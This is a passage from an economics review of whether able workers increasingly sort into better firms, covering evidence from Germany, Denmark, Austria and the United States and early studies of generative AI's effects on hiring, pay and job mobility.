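| Pay gap between firms halves | 0.50 | 0.010 | 19% |
| Share of workers at a firm of their own rank falls to 66% | 0.32 | 0.013 | 20% |

If technology made ability less valuable everywhere and no one changed firms, sorting's share of wage variance could rise. The correlation falls only in the last row, where workers change firms.

An uncorrected AKM correlation could also fall because people changed jobs less often, which would worsen limited mobility bias. Corrected estimates avoid this problem, but they usually pool several years of data, so a sudden change would show up slowly. Borovičková and Shimer can estimate a correlation for a single year, though only from workers who change employers after a spell of unemployment in that year.

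Their simulations show that AKM could miss the change altogether if each worker earns the most at the firm that suits them. In that model, their own measure falls from 1 towards 0 as the loss from a poor match shrinks, but the AKM correlation is close to zero even when sorting is perfect, so it can barely fall. In a model where better firms nearly always pay more, both measures follow true sorting quite well.

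If sorting turned negative, measures based on wages might not show it. When Borovičková and Shimer make workers and firms easy to substitute for each other in the first model, the most able workers go to less productive firms, but these firms pay more, so the wage correlation stays positive. Profit or productivity data could reveal the reversal.

Ranking firms by pay could also make sorting seem to weaken when it has not. If the most productive firms standardized their work and cut pay, as in Fukui and colleagues' model, they would fall in the ranking, and able workers who stayed there would seem to be at worse firms. If firms were ranked by productivity instead, measured sorting would not change unless workers moved.

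Economists can use Eeckhout and Kircher's method to test whether complementarity itself has weakened. If workers began to accept a wider range of firms while the gap between each worker's highest and lowest pay stayed the same, complementarity would have weakened. If the pay gap widened too, higher search costs could explain both changes.

Test scores would show whether the best firms still employed the same kinds of people. But if a new technology made the tested skills less important and other skills more important, sorting measured by test scores would look weaker even if the best firms were hiring the most productive workers as successfully as before.

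## Has sorting by ability grown, and did earlier technologies cause it?

From the 1980s to the 2010s, high-wage workers became more likely to work at high-wage firms in West Germany, the United States and Denmark, and among men in Austria. It is less certain that abler workers moved to better firms, because these estimates infer both ability and firm quality from pay. Computers, software and industrial robots spread over the same decades without preventing sorting from growing, and there is some evidence that they strengthened it.

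### Four countries where sorting increased

The best-known European estimates come from Card, Heining and Kline (2012), in *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality*. They estimated the AKM model on social security records for men in full-time jobs, separately for four periods between 1985 and 2009. The correlation between worker and establishment effects rose from close to zero in the first period to about 0.25 in the last. The growing covariance between the two accounts for about a third of the rise in the variance of wages, wider differences between workers for about 40%, and wider differences between establishments for about 25%.

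Over the same years, better-educated West Germans increasingly worked at high-wage establishments and less-educated West Germans at low-wage ones. Card and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase in the wage return to schooling to this change. Data on pay by education alone is not enough to tell this change apart from a general rise in how much employers value schooling.

*Firming Up Inequality* attributes two-thirds of the rise in the variance of log earnings in the United States from 1978 to 2013 to growing differences between firms. Sorting into high-wage firms accounts for roughly half of that, or about a third of the total rise, much as in West Germany.

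The Danish series is the longest. *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend* covers about 3 million workers and 188,000 firms in the business sector from 1980 to 2019. It estimates a single effect for each worker and each firm over the whole period, so the correlation between worker and firm effects can change only when people change jobs, enter work or leave it. This correlation rose from 0.06 in 1980 to 0.10 in 1990, 0.15 in 2000 and 0.17 in 2010.

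Borovičková reports a correlation for each year in Austria, using the method she developed with Shimer. Among men, it rose from 0.43 in 1986 to about 0.49 in 1997, stayed there until 2007, and reached 0.55 in 2018. Among women, it gradually fell. The Austrian records show days worked but not hours, so a part-time job looks like a low-paid one. About a third of employed women worked part time, and the share was growing, which may explain the decline.

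| Country | Period | Change in sorting | Limited mobility bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, men | 1985–2009 | Correlation up from about 0 to 0.25 | Not corrected |
| United States | 1978–2013 | Accounts for about a third of the rise in earnings variance | Not corrected, but stable in later years |
| Denmark | 1980–2019 | Correlation up from 0.06 to 0.18 | Increase survives correction |
| Austria, men | 1986–2018 | Correlation up from 0.43 to 0.55 | Method avoids it |
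| Austria, women | 1986–2018 | Correlation down | Method avoids it, but part-time work distorts the trend |

The levels are not comparable between countries, because the Austrian method also counts some coworker sorting.

The economists Christina Håkanson, Erik Lindqvist and Jonas Vlachos used test scores rather than pay to measure ability when they studied how workers sorted across Swedish firms between 1986 and 2008. With test scores alone, however, researchers can measure only coworker sorting.

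### Could the increase be a statistical error?

Limited mobility bias distorts estimates of the level of sorting, but if the bias is equally large at the start and end of a period, the estimated change is still correct.

In Denmark, the bias appears to have been stable over time. *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend* applied the leave-out correction to eight-year windows and found a correlation about 0.10 higher than without it, but much the same increase over time. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) compared the United States in 2001–2006 and 2010–2015 and also found a large bias that hardly changed. This supports the American trend for its last decade or so, but the comparison doesn't cover the 1980s and 1990s.

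Comparing periods of different lengths could easily create a false trend. Uncorrected estimates put sorting's share of earnings variance at about 1% with six years of American data, but below −20% with two years, because the shorter period contains fewer moves between firms. Bonhomme and colleagues find that corrected estimates barely differ between the two periods. The four West German periods are all seven or eight years long, so comparing them avoids this error.

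The West German increase is still the least secure of the four. The gap between the uncorrected AKM estimates for Austria and the newer ones is larger than the whole West German increase, so a large enough fall in the bias could have produced that increase. The change in where educated people work is reassuring, though, because schooling is recorded rather than estimated by the regression.

### Which firms grew

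*Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend* also examines how sorting increased. It gives each job a sorting contribution by measuring how many standard deviations the worker effect and the firm effect are above or below their averages, counting below as negative, and multiplying the two numbers. The average contribution across all jobs is the correlation between worker and firm effects. A job contributes 1 if the worker and firm are both one standard deviation above average or both one below, and −1 if one is above and the other is below by that amount.

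A Danish firm's average contribution to sorting hardly changed over its life. Sorting grew entirely because employment moved from firms with low contributions to firms with high ones. About 60% of the increase came from surviving firms that grew or shrank, and 40% from new firms replacing those that closed. The growing firms did not necessarily pay well, since a low-wage firm with low-wage workers also has a high contribution.

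These findings narrow the possible causes. If a new technology had made existing high-wage firms choosier in hiring, their average contributions should have risen. Technology could still have mattered by expanding firms that already employed able people, or by creating industries whose firms hired such people from the start.

How sorting increased is less clear. In Denmark, most of the reallocation happened through workers moving directly from one job to another. *The Role of Labor Market Entry and Exports in Sorting* (Smith, 2018) attributes about half of the increase in West Germany to young people entering the labour market and finds a more limited role for job-to-job moves. If sorting grows mainly through new entrants, a change in what firms want could take decades to affect the whole workforce.

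### What happened after 2010

Sorting may have stopped growing in some countries during the 2010s. The Danish correlation peaked at about 0.19 in 2015 and was 0.18 in 2019, a fall too small to conclude much from. Among Austrian men, the correlation was still rising in 2018.

Most of the evidence for other countries concerns pay gaps between firms. Gola and Zhao (2023), in *A Firm Link*, find that the variance of log earnings between firms in Norway rose by 0.022 from 1995 to 2014, then fell by 0.008 from 2015 to 2019. They treat the two periods separately because in 2015 Norway changed how employers report earnings. They also cite similar reversals elsewhere. Between-firm inequality fell slightly in the United States between 2014 and 2018 and in Germany in the late 2010s, and overall wage inequality fell in Sweden between 2014 and 2016.

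These reversals do not necessarily mean that sorting weakened. Firms' average pay can also converge because they offer more similar pay to the same worker. In Gola and Zhao's model, however, there is a direct link. If firms pay no premiums of their own, and the scales for skill and productivity are suitably chosen, then

between-firm share of wage inequality = (correlation of skill and firm productivity)².

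The between-firm share in Norway fell by 3 percentage points after 2015. If it fell from 47%, roughly Bonhomme and colleagues' estimate for 2009–2014, the formula implies that the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66. So even if weaker sorting explained the whole reversal, who worked where would have changed only slightly.

The Swedish test-score data end in 2008, the West German estimates in 2009 and the American ones in 2013. The Austrian series end in 2018, and the Danish and Norwegian ones in 2019. All end before the release of ChatGPT, so none of these trends can reflect the effects of generative AI.

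### The shrinking pay advantage of large firms

The pay premium at large American firms has fallen, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors documented in 2018. This premium is the difference between what large and small firms pay the same worker, so its fall is a separate matter from sorting.

The two can move separately, as a simple example shows. Suppose half of all workers are abler, half of all jobs are at large firms, and abler workers' log pay is 0.6 higher than other workers' wherever they work.

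| | Large-firm premium for a given worker | Share of abler workers at large firms | Gap in average log pay between large and small firms | Correlation of ability and firm size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 75% | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Premium halves | 0.20 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Abler workers spread out | 0.40 | 50% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Premium halves and sorting strengthens | 0.20 | 90% | 0.68 | 0.8 |

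In the second row, large firms pay less but employ the same people. In the third row, large firms still pay the full premium, but sorting has disappeared. In the last row, the gap in average pay between large and small firms is nearly as large as at the start, and the change could be detected only from records of individual workers' moves.

In the United States, the premium seems to have fallen while sorting grew. According to Bonhomme and colleagues, *Firming Up Inequality* found that firm effects contributed less to earnings inequality over time, while sorting contributed more.

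A smaller premium gives workers less reason to prefer a large firm, so it could eventually affect sorting. But it would weaken the sorting of able workers into large firms only if able workers responded more than others did. Large firms are also not always the better ones, so sorting into large firms could weaken while sorting into better firms strengthened. This would happen if able workers moved from large retailers to small software companies with better technology.

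### Software and the tasks that remain

Technology could have strengthened sorting even if whole industries adopted it together. *Technological Change, Firm Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality* (2023) models an industry-wide change that favours skilled workers. In the model, the most productive firms expand, pay gaps between firms widen for equally skilled workers, and skilled workers sort more strongly into the more productive firms.

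In *The Remainder Effect*, Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) propose a different mechanism, in which automation makes it more valuable to do the remaining tasks well. This resembles Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism. Their historical example is cotton weaving in the nineteenth-century United States. Looms took over many tasks, but weavers still had to replace bobbins, straighten the cloth and repair broken threads. As weavers needed less time per yard of cloth, mills gave each of them more looms to look after.

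Suppose a skilled weaver gets one more yard an hour out of each loom than a beginner. The skilled weaver then makes two more yards an hour if each of them runs two looms, and eight more if each runs eight. In the actual mills, new weavers quadrupled their hourly output in about a year, and weavers' real pay rose substantially over the century. The labour needed for a yard of cloth fell by 98%, and Bessen and colleagues attribute about a quarter of that decrease to better work rather than new inventions.

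If all mills had the same looms, a skilled weaver would be equally valuable at each. If some mills automate further than others, they have more to gain from skilled weavers and can outbid the rest for them, which strengthens sorting.

The theory also explains why so much of the growth in inequality was between firms. If automation makes good work more valuable at the firms that automate, those firms hire better workers and pay more, so pay differences between firms widen. A machine that only replaces clerks would instead lower clerks' market wages everywhere, which mainly widens pay differences inside firms.

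Bessen and colleagues test this with online job advertisements. They measure a firm's investment in software for its own use by the share of its advertised jobs that are for software developers, and look for sudden, large increases. After such an increase, firms raise their skill requirements more than other firms do, for every kind of skill the study measures, including cognitive, social and technical skills. This holds for jobs with and without a degree requirement, and for both routine and nonroutine work. The firms also offer higher pay for most kinds of job. The comparison accounts for changes in management, outsourcing, demand and local labour markets.

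In a second test, which covers job advertisements in general, firms that offer more pay than others for similar jobs also tend to ask for more skills, which is a form of sorting. Most of this correlation disappears when Bessen and colleagues account for software investment.

The before-and-after comparison is the stronger evidence that software raises the demand for skill. The second test is weaker because a well-managed firm might invest in software, pay well and ask for many skills without any one of these causing the others. Both tests also rely on what employers ask for, and an employer who asks for better workers may not get them. The average sorting contribution of Danish firms hardly changed, so they do not seem to have upgraded their workforces as the job advertisements suggest. Both findings can be true if only a few firms invested heavily, or if software helped those firms grow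 more than it changed whom they employed.

Software is at least a large enough investment to be a plausible cause. American firms invested over $400 billion in it in 2019, compared with $7 billion in robots. Håkanson, Lindqvist and Vlachos also link the sorting of Swedish workers by test score to the growing information technology sector. But their study doesn't measure the technology each firm used, as Bessen and colleagues point out. Its result could mean that software made firms in general keener to hire able workers, or just that an industry that had always hired them grew.

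### Robots in Italian provinces

*Robot Adoption, Worker-Firm Sorting and Wage Inequality* (Faia, Ottaviano and Spinella, 2022) finds that sorting grew more in Italian provinces where industrial robots spread faster. One might have expected robots, more than other technologies, to make ability less important.

The study uses social security records of employment contracts from 1983 to 2020. To reduce limited mobility bias, it groups firms into classes with similar pay, and workers into types. It then estimates the correlation between worker types and firm classes in each province every two years, using overlapping four-year windows.

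Provinces that buy many robots may differ from others in ways that also affect sorting. Faia and colleagues therefore predict a province's exposure from its mix of industries and the spread of robots through those industries in the United States, Japan and several other European countries, instead of using the province's own purchases. Suppose car makers employ 20% of workers in one province and 5% in another. If robots in the car industry abroad increase by 10 for a given amount of value added, and robots in other industries don't increase, the predicted increase is 2 in the first province and 0.5 in the second.

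Greater exposure to robots raised both sorting into high-wage firms and coworker sorting. The high-wage firms also had higher output per worker, so pay seems a reasonable guide to firm quality in this case. The high-wage workers tended to do more complex and less routine work.

Faia and colleagues think robots reduced the demand for routine work but increased the demand for people who know how to run a particular automated system, even if their jobs were routine. Such a specialist may be worth a great deal to a firm with the right machines and little to any other. That could explain why people doing similar work clustered in the same firms. Part of the increase in sorting may therefore reflect how specialized skills match particular firms, which a single scale of ability would not capture.

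The method has two main limitations. Anything else that affected the car industry worldwide, such as Chinese competition, would have affected the same Italian provinces and could be mistaken for an effect of robots. A comparison between provinces also cannot show how much robots contributed to sorting in Italy as a whole, because it leaves out whatever affected all provinces equally.

Automation may make firms and workers more selective. Faia, Laffitte and colleagues (2020), in *Automation, Globalization and Vanishing Jobs*, argue that a well-matched worker and firm get more out of automation than a poorly matched pair. Both sides then have more reason to wait for a good match, so people stay unemployed for longer, and employment may fall. Their data on 92 occupations in 13 European countries from 1995 to 2010 are consistent with this.

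### When firms contract out low-paid work

Sorting can increase even if everyone keeps doing the same work. Suppose a high-paying firm employs three engineers and a cleaner, and a low-paying firm employs one engineer and three cleaners. The correlation between being an engineer and working at the high-paying firm is 0.5. If the high-paying firm outsources its cleaning to a contractor that pays as little as the low-paying firm, and the contractor hires the same cleaner for the same offices, the correlation rises to 0.77. Pay inequality also grows, but output may not change.

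Outsourcing could account for part of the American trend. If employers contracted out cleaning, security and catering, we would expect well-paid occupations to become more concentrated in well-paying workplaces, which is what Wilmers and Aeppli find. They also cite evidence that more employers now have a staff in which nearly everyone does similar work.

In Denmark, administrative and support services, which include cleaning, security and temporary staffing, grew from 1% to 7% of business-sector employment between 1980 and 2019. But if outsourcing had driven the increase in sorting, the average sorting contributions of high-wage firms that shed low-wage staff would have risen. Firms' averages were stable, so outsourcing by existing firms probably explains little of the Danish increase. It may have mattered more among new firms, which can buy these services from the start instead of hiring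 their own staff.

Outsourcing also does not explain the results of Bessen and colleagues, who account for it and still find that firms ask for more skills after investing in software. They find this increase within many kinds of job, which is further evidence against outsourcing as the explanation, because contracting out cleaning would not change what a firm looks for in its accountants.

### Trade and the decline of manufacturing

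Many people with little education used to be able to get factory jobs at high-wage firms. When manufacturing shrinks, these workers need new employers, which may pay less.

*Diverging paths* tests this with data on half of all male employees in West Germany, using the fact that trade with China and Eastern Europe affected some industries more than others. Sorting increased where trade moved more employment out of manufacturing. Workers with little education who had done routine tasks were less likely than others to find jobs at high-paying service firms. These firms had always hired fewer such workers than factories did, so this could happen without them becoming any choosier.

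*Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend* attributes only about a fifth of the firm side of the increase in sorting in Denmark to shifts between industries, even though manufacturing fell from 38% of business employment in 1980 to 21% in 2019. The firm side is about 55% of the total increase, so shifts between industries account for roughly 11% of the total, or little more than 0.01 of the 0.12 rise in the correlation. New firms opening and old ones closing within industries mattered about four times as much.

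The effects of trade and technology are hard to separate because both eliminate factory jobs. *The impact of trade and technology on wage components* (Borrs and Knauth, 2016) attributes up to 19% of the recent rise in overall German wage inequality to trade and about 17% to technology, which it measures by how many routine jobs an industry cut. The technology effect came mainly through wider differences between workers, so this result does not show that technology moved able people to better firms.

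Foreign competition and offshoring may also have opposite effects on sorting. In the 13-country study, offshoring made firms and workers less selective, while automation made them more selective. If that is right, offshoring tended to weaken sorting during these decades, and technology or some other cause must have more than offset it.

### Better-educated workers and larger firms

Some of the growth in sorting may come from changes in the workers. The share of Danish business employees with a master's degree or a doctorate rose from 2% in 1980 to 15% in 2019, while the share with only primary schooling fell from 42% to 15%. According to *Unpacking the Wage Sorting Trend*, changes on the firm side explain 55% of the increase in sorting, and rising education explains most of the rest. Graduates were concentrated in firms that had high sorting contributions anyway, rather than sorting more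 strongly in every firm, so the effect of rising education is hard to separate from the effect of those firms' growth.

Wage bargaining in Germany also changed. The share of West German workers whose pay was set outside industry-wide agreements rose from 27% in 1995 to 44% in 2007. Card and colleagues find that many newer establishments stayed out of these agreements and paid relatively low wages. That made it easier for a low-wage sector to grow alongside the older firms. If that sector hired mostly less skilled people, measured sorting would have increased even without new technology.

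Gola and Zhao use their model to compare several causes of the rise in wage inequality in Norway from 1995 to 2014. Each firm in the model needs people for the same range of simple and complex tasks, and more productive firms employ abler people on average. Gola and Zhao attribute 62% of the rise to a fall in the cost of managing a large workforce. As that cost fell, the most productive firms expanded and offered more of the jobs where skill matters most, which strengthened sorting.

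In Eeckhout and Kircher's model, by contrast, better firms that become good at managing many people may hire more workers instead of abler ones. In Gola and Zhao's model, Norwegian firms cannot do this, because every firm must fill its complex tasks in the same proportion however large it gets. Software that makes supervision easier could therefore have strengthened or weakened sorting, depending on whether firms can replace skilled people with a larger number of less skilled ones.

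By the model's estimate, differences in skill between Norwegian workers also grew sharply over the same period. But in this model, a wider spread of skill is mathematically identical to a technology that makes skill more productive. Doubling the differences between workers has the same effect on pay and on who works where as doubling the value of each difference. We therefore can't tell from the 62% how much of the remaining increase came from technology and how much from schools and universities.

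## Do employers value ability less since generative AI arrived?

Clients on the freelance platform Upwork seem to value ability less than they did before generative AI, at least for work that AI does well. In ordinary jobs, pay and hiring have changed most for junior workers in exposed occupations, which have many tasks that AI could do or speed up. Studies so far do not show whether ability itself has lost value in these jobs, or whether any loss has been larger at the best firms.

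### Smaller gaps between workers on the same task

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in a 2025 study that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and that novices gained the most. But novices are not necessarily less able than experienced agents. If the assistant mainly passes on what experienced agents have learned, it may help all novices catch up with their seniors without narrowing the gap between able novices and less able ones.

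Many other experiments compare people by how well they performed without AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. On simple tasks, weaker performers tend to gain the most. Some of that gain may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged, so the experiment partly measures the AI's ability instead of theirs.

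The results are mixed on complex tasks. The review counts a task as complex if it meets at least three of four conditions: it requires a lot of knowledge, its goal is unclear, it depends on other tasks, or it requires knowing the context. Over 70% of the experiments use simple tasks, which could help explain why seven of the ten studies that Benzell and Myers counted found a narrower gap between workers.

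Ability can also make AI more useful. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that people gain more from AI when they know the project well and judge their own abilities accurately. Teams gain more when their members have higher cognitive ability.

Even a clear narrowing of the gap inside one firm does not show that sorting has become less valuable. In the multiplicative example, the abler worker produces 2 more than the other at the better firm and 1 more at the lesser firm, so the gain from sorting is 1. Suppose an experiment at the better firm finds that AI cuts the difference there from 2 to 1. The new gain from sorting depends on what AI does at the other firm, where nobody ran an experiment:

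| Extra output from the abler worker at the other firm, with AI | Gain from sorting |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |

If AI eliminates the difference at the lesser firm, sorting is worth as much as before, even though both firms depend less on ability. If the experiment instead took place at the lesser firm and cut the difference there to 0.5, the gain from sorting could have risen to 1.5, provided nothing changed at the better firm. That could happen if better firms do more of the complex work where AI does not reliably help weaker workers catch up.

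To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same tool to able and less able workers at better and worse firms, and compare the differences in units of output.

### What clients pay attention to on Upwork

Hiring decisions are a more direct sign of what employers value. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) use Upwork records to test whether AI has made clients treat freelancers as more interchangeable, as the commoditization model predicts. They collected 201,857 profiles in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 workers who had started a contract in 2022 and listed a job category. These workers received 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

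Siddiq and Zhang divide what clients can see into four parts:

- self-presentation, such as the worker's title, description and skill tags
- credentials, such as education, past jobs and a portfolio
- reputation, such as ratings and written feedback
- price, which is the posted hourly rate

They call the first three human-capital signals. A language model turns the text into numbers, and a separate regression for each quarter uses all four parts to predict how many contracts each worker gets. They measure each part's contribution by refitting the regression with every combination of parts and averaging what that part adds. For example, suppose there were only two parts, credentials and reputation. If credentials raised a worker's predicted demand by 0.2 on their own, but by only 0.1 once the regression included reputation, their contribution would be the average, 0.15.

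A category's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that would take half the time or less with a language model, without lowering quality. It is 2% for photography, 20% for accounting and 80% for legal translation, one of the most exposed categories on the platform. Siddiq and Zhang compare how the contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed categories. The table shows the estimated change in the most exposed categories relative to a category with no exposure.

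| | Whole period after ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human-capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand gap between workers with strong and weak signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand gap between higher-priced and lower-priced workers | −3.2%, not statistically significant | −7.9% |

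The 7.8% fall is weaker evidence than it seems. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so their total had to fall when demand fell in exposed categories. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does. If clients need fewer translators, a translator's profile will predict fewer contracts, even if clients choose among translators the same way as before.

The rise for price is more informative because it goes against the overall fall. In the last four quarters, demand moved towards cheaper workers, which fits the idea that clients see less difference between workers and so care more about cost. The rise could also have meant that clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, but demand should then have moved towards expensive workers.

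The demand gap between workers with strong and weak signals also narrowed more in exposed categories. Siddiq and Zhang define strong signals by how much a worker's profile raised predicted demand before ChatGPT. This measure correlates at 0.71 with the demand workers actually had, so the result may partly reflect what happened to busy freelancers in general. The price result does not have this problem, because having a high price is almost unrelated to having strong signals (correlation 0.07).

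Siddiq and Zhang think the change goes beyond clients losing trust in what freelancers write about themselves now that AI can write it for them. That loss of trust would explain why self-presentation lost 2.8%, but credentials and reputation lost about the same, 2.4% and 2.9%, and AI cannot easily give someone a degree or years of good reviews. This comparison alone does not settle the question, because I expect the drop in demand for whole categories to affect all three signals too.

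Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, so they had to use a description rewritten in 2025 in place of the one clients read in 2021. Reputation is the exception, because they could reconstruct it for every quarter. The data exclude workers who closed their accounts before March 2026 and newcomers who had no contract in 2022. They also lack cover letters and the order in which Upwork listed workers in search results.

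The effect could be smaller in ordinary employment than on Upwork, where contracts are short and usually have a clear end product. A client who needs one document translated may accept any competent version, while a firm filling a permanent post also cares about what the person will learn and whom they might later manage.

The study's main limitation for understanding sorting is that it does not rank clients by quality. It suggests that clients as a group value human capital less in exposed categories, but the change could be largest among the best clients, largest among the worst, or the same for all. Applying the same method separately to more and less productive clients would show which.

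### Skills that firms stopped asking for

Job postings cover ordinary employment and show which skills firms say they want. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) examines about 11 million postings by 1,820 listed US companies, from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. It looks for skills used in organizing work, and compares companies in industries with above-average exposure to generative AI with the other companies.

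| Skill | Change in the number of postings that ask for it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring performance | −23.2% |
| Dividing work into tasks, such as planning and scheduling | −23.0% |
| Written communication | −21.4% |
| Coordination | −21.3% |
| Solving unexpected operational problems | −19.0% |
| Real-time communication | −18.5% |
| Staffing, assigning tasks, designing incentives, resolving conflict | No clear change |

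Part of this reflects weaker hiring overall. When Devigili and colleagues account for each company's total number of postings, only the falls for coordination and task division remain, so those two are harder to explain by a general slump. The results are much the same when they exclude technology and professional-services companies.

These are particular skills, not ability in general, and a company that no longer asks its engineers to be good at scheduling may want better engineers than before. The results contrast with those of Bessen and colleagues, who found that firms asked for more of every kind of skill after investing heavily in software. But Bessen and colleagues identified the firms that invested, while this study measures only how exposed each company's industry was. It also covers only the first year after ChatGPT's release, so the companies may have been acting on what they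 expected AI to do.

The fall in coordination skills may matter more for coworker sorting. Devigili and colleagues suggest that AI lets one person handle more of a job, so workers depend less on each other. If so, able workers lose less from having weak colleagues than in Kremer's O-ring model, and have less reason to cluster in the same firms.

Exposed companies also advertised fewer management jobs relative to other jobs, which suggests that each manager now supervises more people. Easier supervision could strengthen or weaken sorting. The postings do not include who was hired, so they cannot be used to tell which is happening.

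### Fewer juniors at the firms that adopt AI

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

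This evidence is about experience rather than ability, and a 23-year-old programmer may be more able than a 45-year-old one. The study's main comparisons are between ages and occupations, so they do not show whether the young people who missed out on jobs were more or less able than those who got them. They also cannot establish that AI caused the gap, which shrinks by about half in one comparison that accounts for how many people in each occupation have degrees.

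Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, come closer to showing which firms hire which workers. They use online résumés from about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms, and count a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it has advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of firms but about 16% of employment.

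From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to that at other firms, and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment did not break from its earlier trend. Slower hiring again explains most of the fall. The adopting firms are larger than average, but size is only a rough guide to quality, so it is unclear whether the openings lost to beginners were at better firms.

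Hosseini and Lichtinger also compare juniors by the prestige of their university, which is an imperfect signal of ability. Graduates of mid-tier universities lost the most, while those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. With made-up numbers, suppose an adopting firm employs 30 juniors from top universities, 40 from the middle and 30 from the bottom, and their numbers fall by 5%, 12% and 5%:

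| University tier | Juniors before | Juniors after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30 | 28.5 | 30% | 31% |
| Middle | 40 | 35.2 | 40% | 38% |
| Bottom | 30 | 28.5 | 30% | 31% |

If the tiers are evenly spaced in ability, the average junior at the firm is as able as before, but juniors' abilities vary more. A fall in junior hiring with this pattern would neither weaken nor strengthen sorting across firms on average. The results do not show top graduates losing the most, as one might expect if employers simply valued ability less, since top graduates are likely to cost more.

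### Lower starting pay, especially at large firms

If firms now see workers as easier to replace, they may pay new ones less. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares more and less exposed occupations within the same US firm and year, in industries that rely on office and professional work. By 2026, starting wages had fallen by 10.8% at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to the 10th, and advertised wages by 8.7%. The falls were largest in junior positions, for workers of all ages, including those over 40.

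The fall is also larger at large firms. Averaged over the years since ChatGPT's release, it is roughly 3% at firms with fewer than 50 employees and 6% at firms with more than 250, assuming the same difference in exposure. This resembles the pay cuts at the largest firms in the commoditization model.

Another possible explanation is that large firms now hire less able people and pay them accordingly. Azar and colleagues find that changes in the education, experience and demographics of new workers explain little of the fall. This makes a large change in who gets hired less likely, but it doesn't rule out a change in ability among people with similar backgrounds. Neither wage measure would show such a change, because the study's starting wages are estimated largely from the job and the firm, and advertised wages are set before a firm has chosen anyone.

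Some skills have gained value. Workers who list generative-AI skills on their profiles get about 8–9% higher starting pay than others in the same kind of job at the same firm. The best firms may now want different strengths rather than less ability, as in Benzell and Myers's example of two workers who trade places.

The payroll and wage studies have partly conflicting results. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted employment and not base pay, while Azar and colleagues find lower pay and no clear change in total employment. These results differ partly because the payroll result concerns the youngest workers, whose job losses barely affect total employment. Starting wages should also respond sooner than the pay of people already in their jobs. But Azar and colleagues also find a fall, though a smaller one of 4.9%, in official data on the typical wage of all workers in an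 occupation, so the disagreement about pay remains.

### Fewer chances to move to a better firm

Sorting could also weaken because workers change jobs less often, even if good firms want able workers as much as ever. Azar and colleagues estimate that direct moves between employers fell by 2.8 percentage points in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, more than a quarter of their earlier level. They find no clear rise in workers leaving employment for long. Ahn and Carollo (2026) use national surveys and also find that job switching fell more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption.

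Such moves matter because able people do not always start at good firms. In Denmark, most of the reallocation behind the growth in sorting came from direct moves between jobs. If an able worker starts at a lesser firm and has fewer chances to leave, they stay mismatched for longer. Having fewer chances to move acts like a higher search cost, which weakens sorting even if complementarity stays the same.

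Fewer moves would also make sorting harder to measure, because they worsen limited mobility bias.

### What a direct estimate would need

Two searches found no direct estimate of sorting between workers and firms after 2022. Some of the inputs to such an estimate exist. For example, Azar and colleagues estimate AKM-style firm effects from advertised wages, but they use them to study how readily workers leave when pay is low, not whether abler workers are at better firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) identifies two tasks for future research that would help: linking measures of AI exposure to matched records of workers and employers, and testing whether large firms and early adopters respond differently from other firms.

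The records would have to follow individual workers from one employer to the next, starting well before ChatGPT's release and continuing long enough after it. An eight-year window, like those used to correct the Danish estimates, would run from 2023 to 2030. Borovičková and Shimer's method works for single years, so it could give an earlier answer.

Ranking both workers and firms using information from before 2023 would keep later changes in pay from affecting the estimate. Ranking firms by current pay could make large firms wrongly look worse, because they seem to have cut starting pay the most in exposed jobs.

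Hiring has changed most for young people, but they have no earlier pay to rank them by. Researchers could rank them by school grades or test scores instead, ideally from before students could use AI for their coursework. Productivity or profits before 2023 would be a better measure of a firm's quality than pay.

Researchers would then need to compare occupations exposed to AI with unexposed ones. Suppose that before ChatGPT's release, 60% of new hires at better firms came from the more able half of workers in both groups of occupations. If that share later fell to 54% in exposed occupations and 59% in the others, the 5-percentage-point difference would suggest that AI had weakened sorting. Data on which firms use AI would sharpen the comparison, because exposure measures only where AI could be used.

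To find out why sorting had weakened, researchers could follow the same workers for several more years. If people were only moving less often, those who did move should still sort as strongly as before. If sorting recovered as workers gained experience, that would suggest that ability had become harder for employers to see, rather than that complementarity had declined.

Denmark has suitable records, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that AI's effects on its labour market were smaller than 1%. Any change in sorting there may still be too small to detect.
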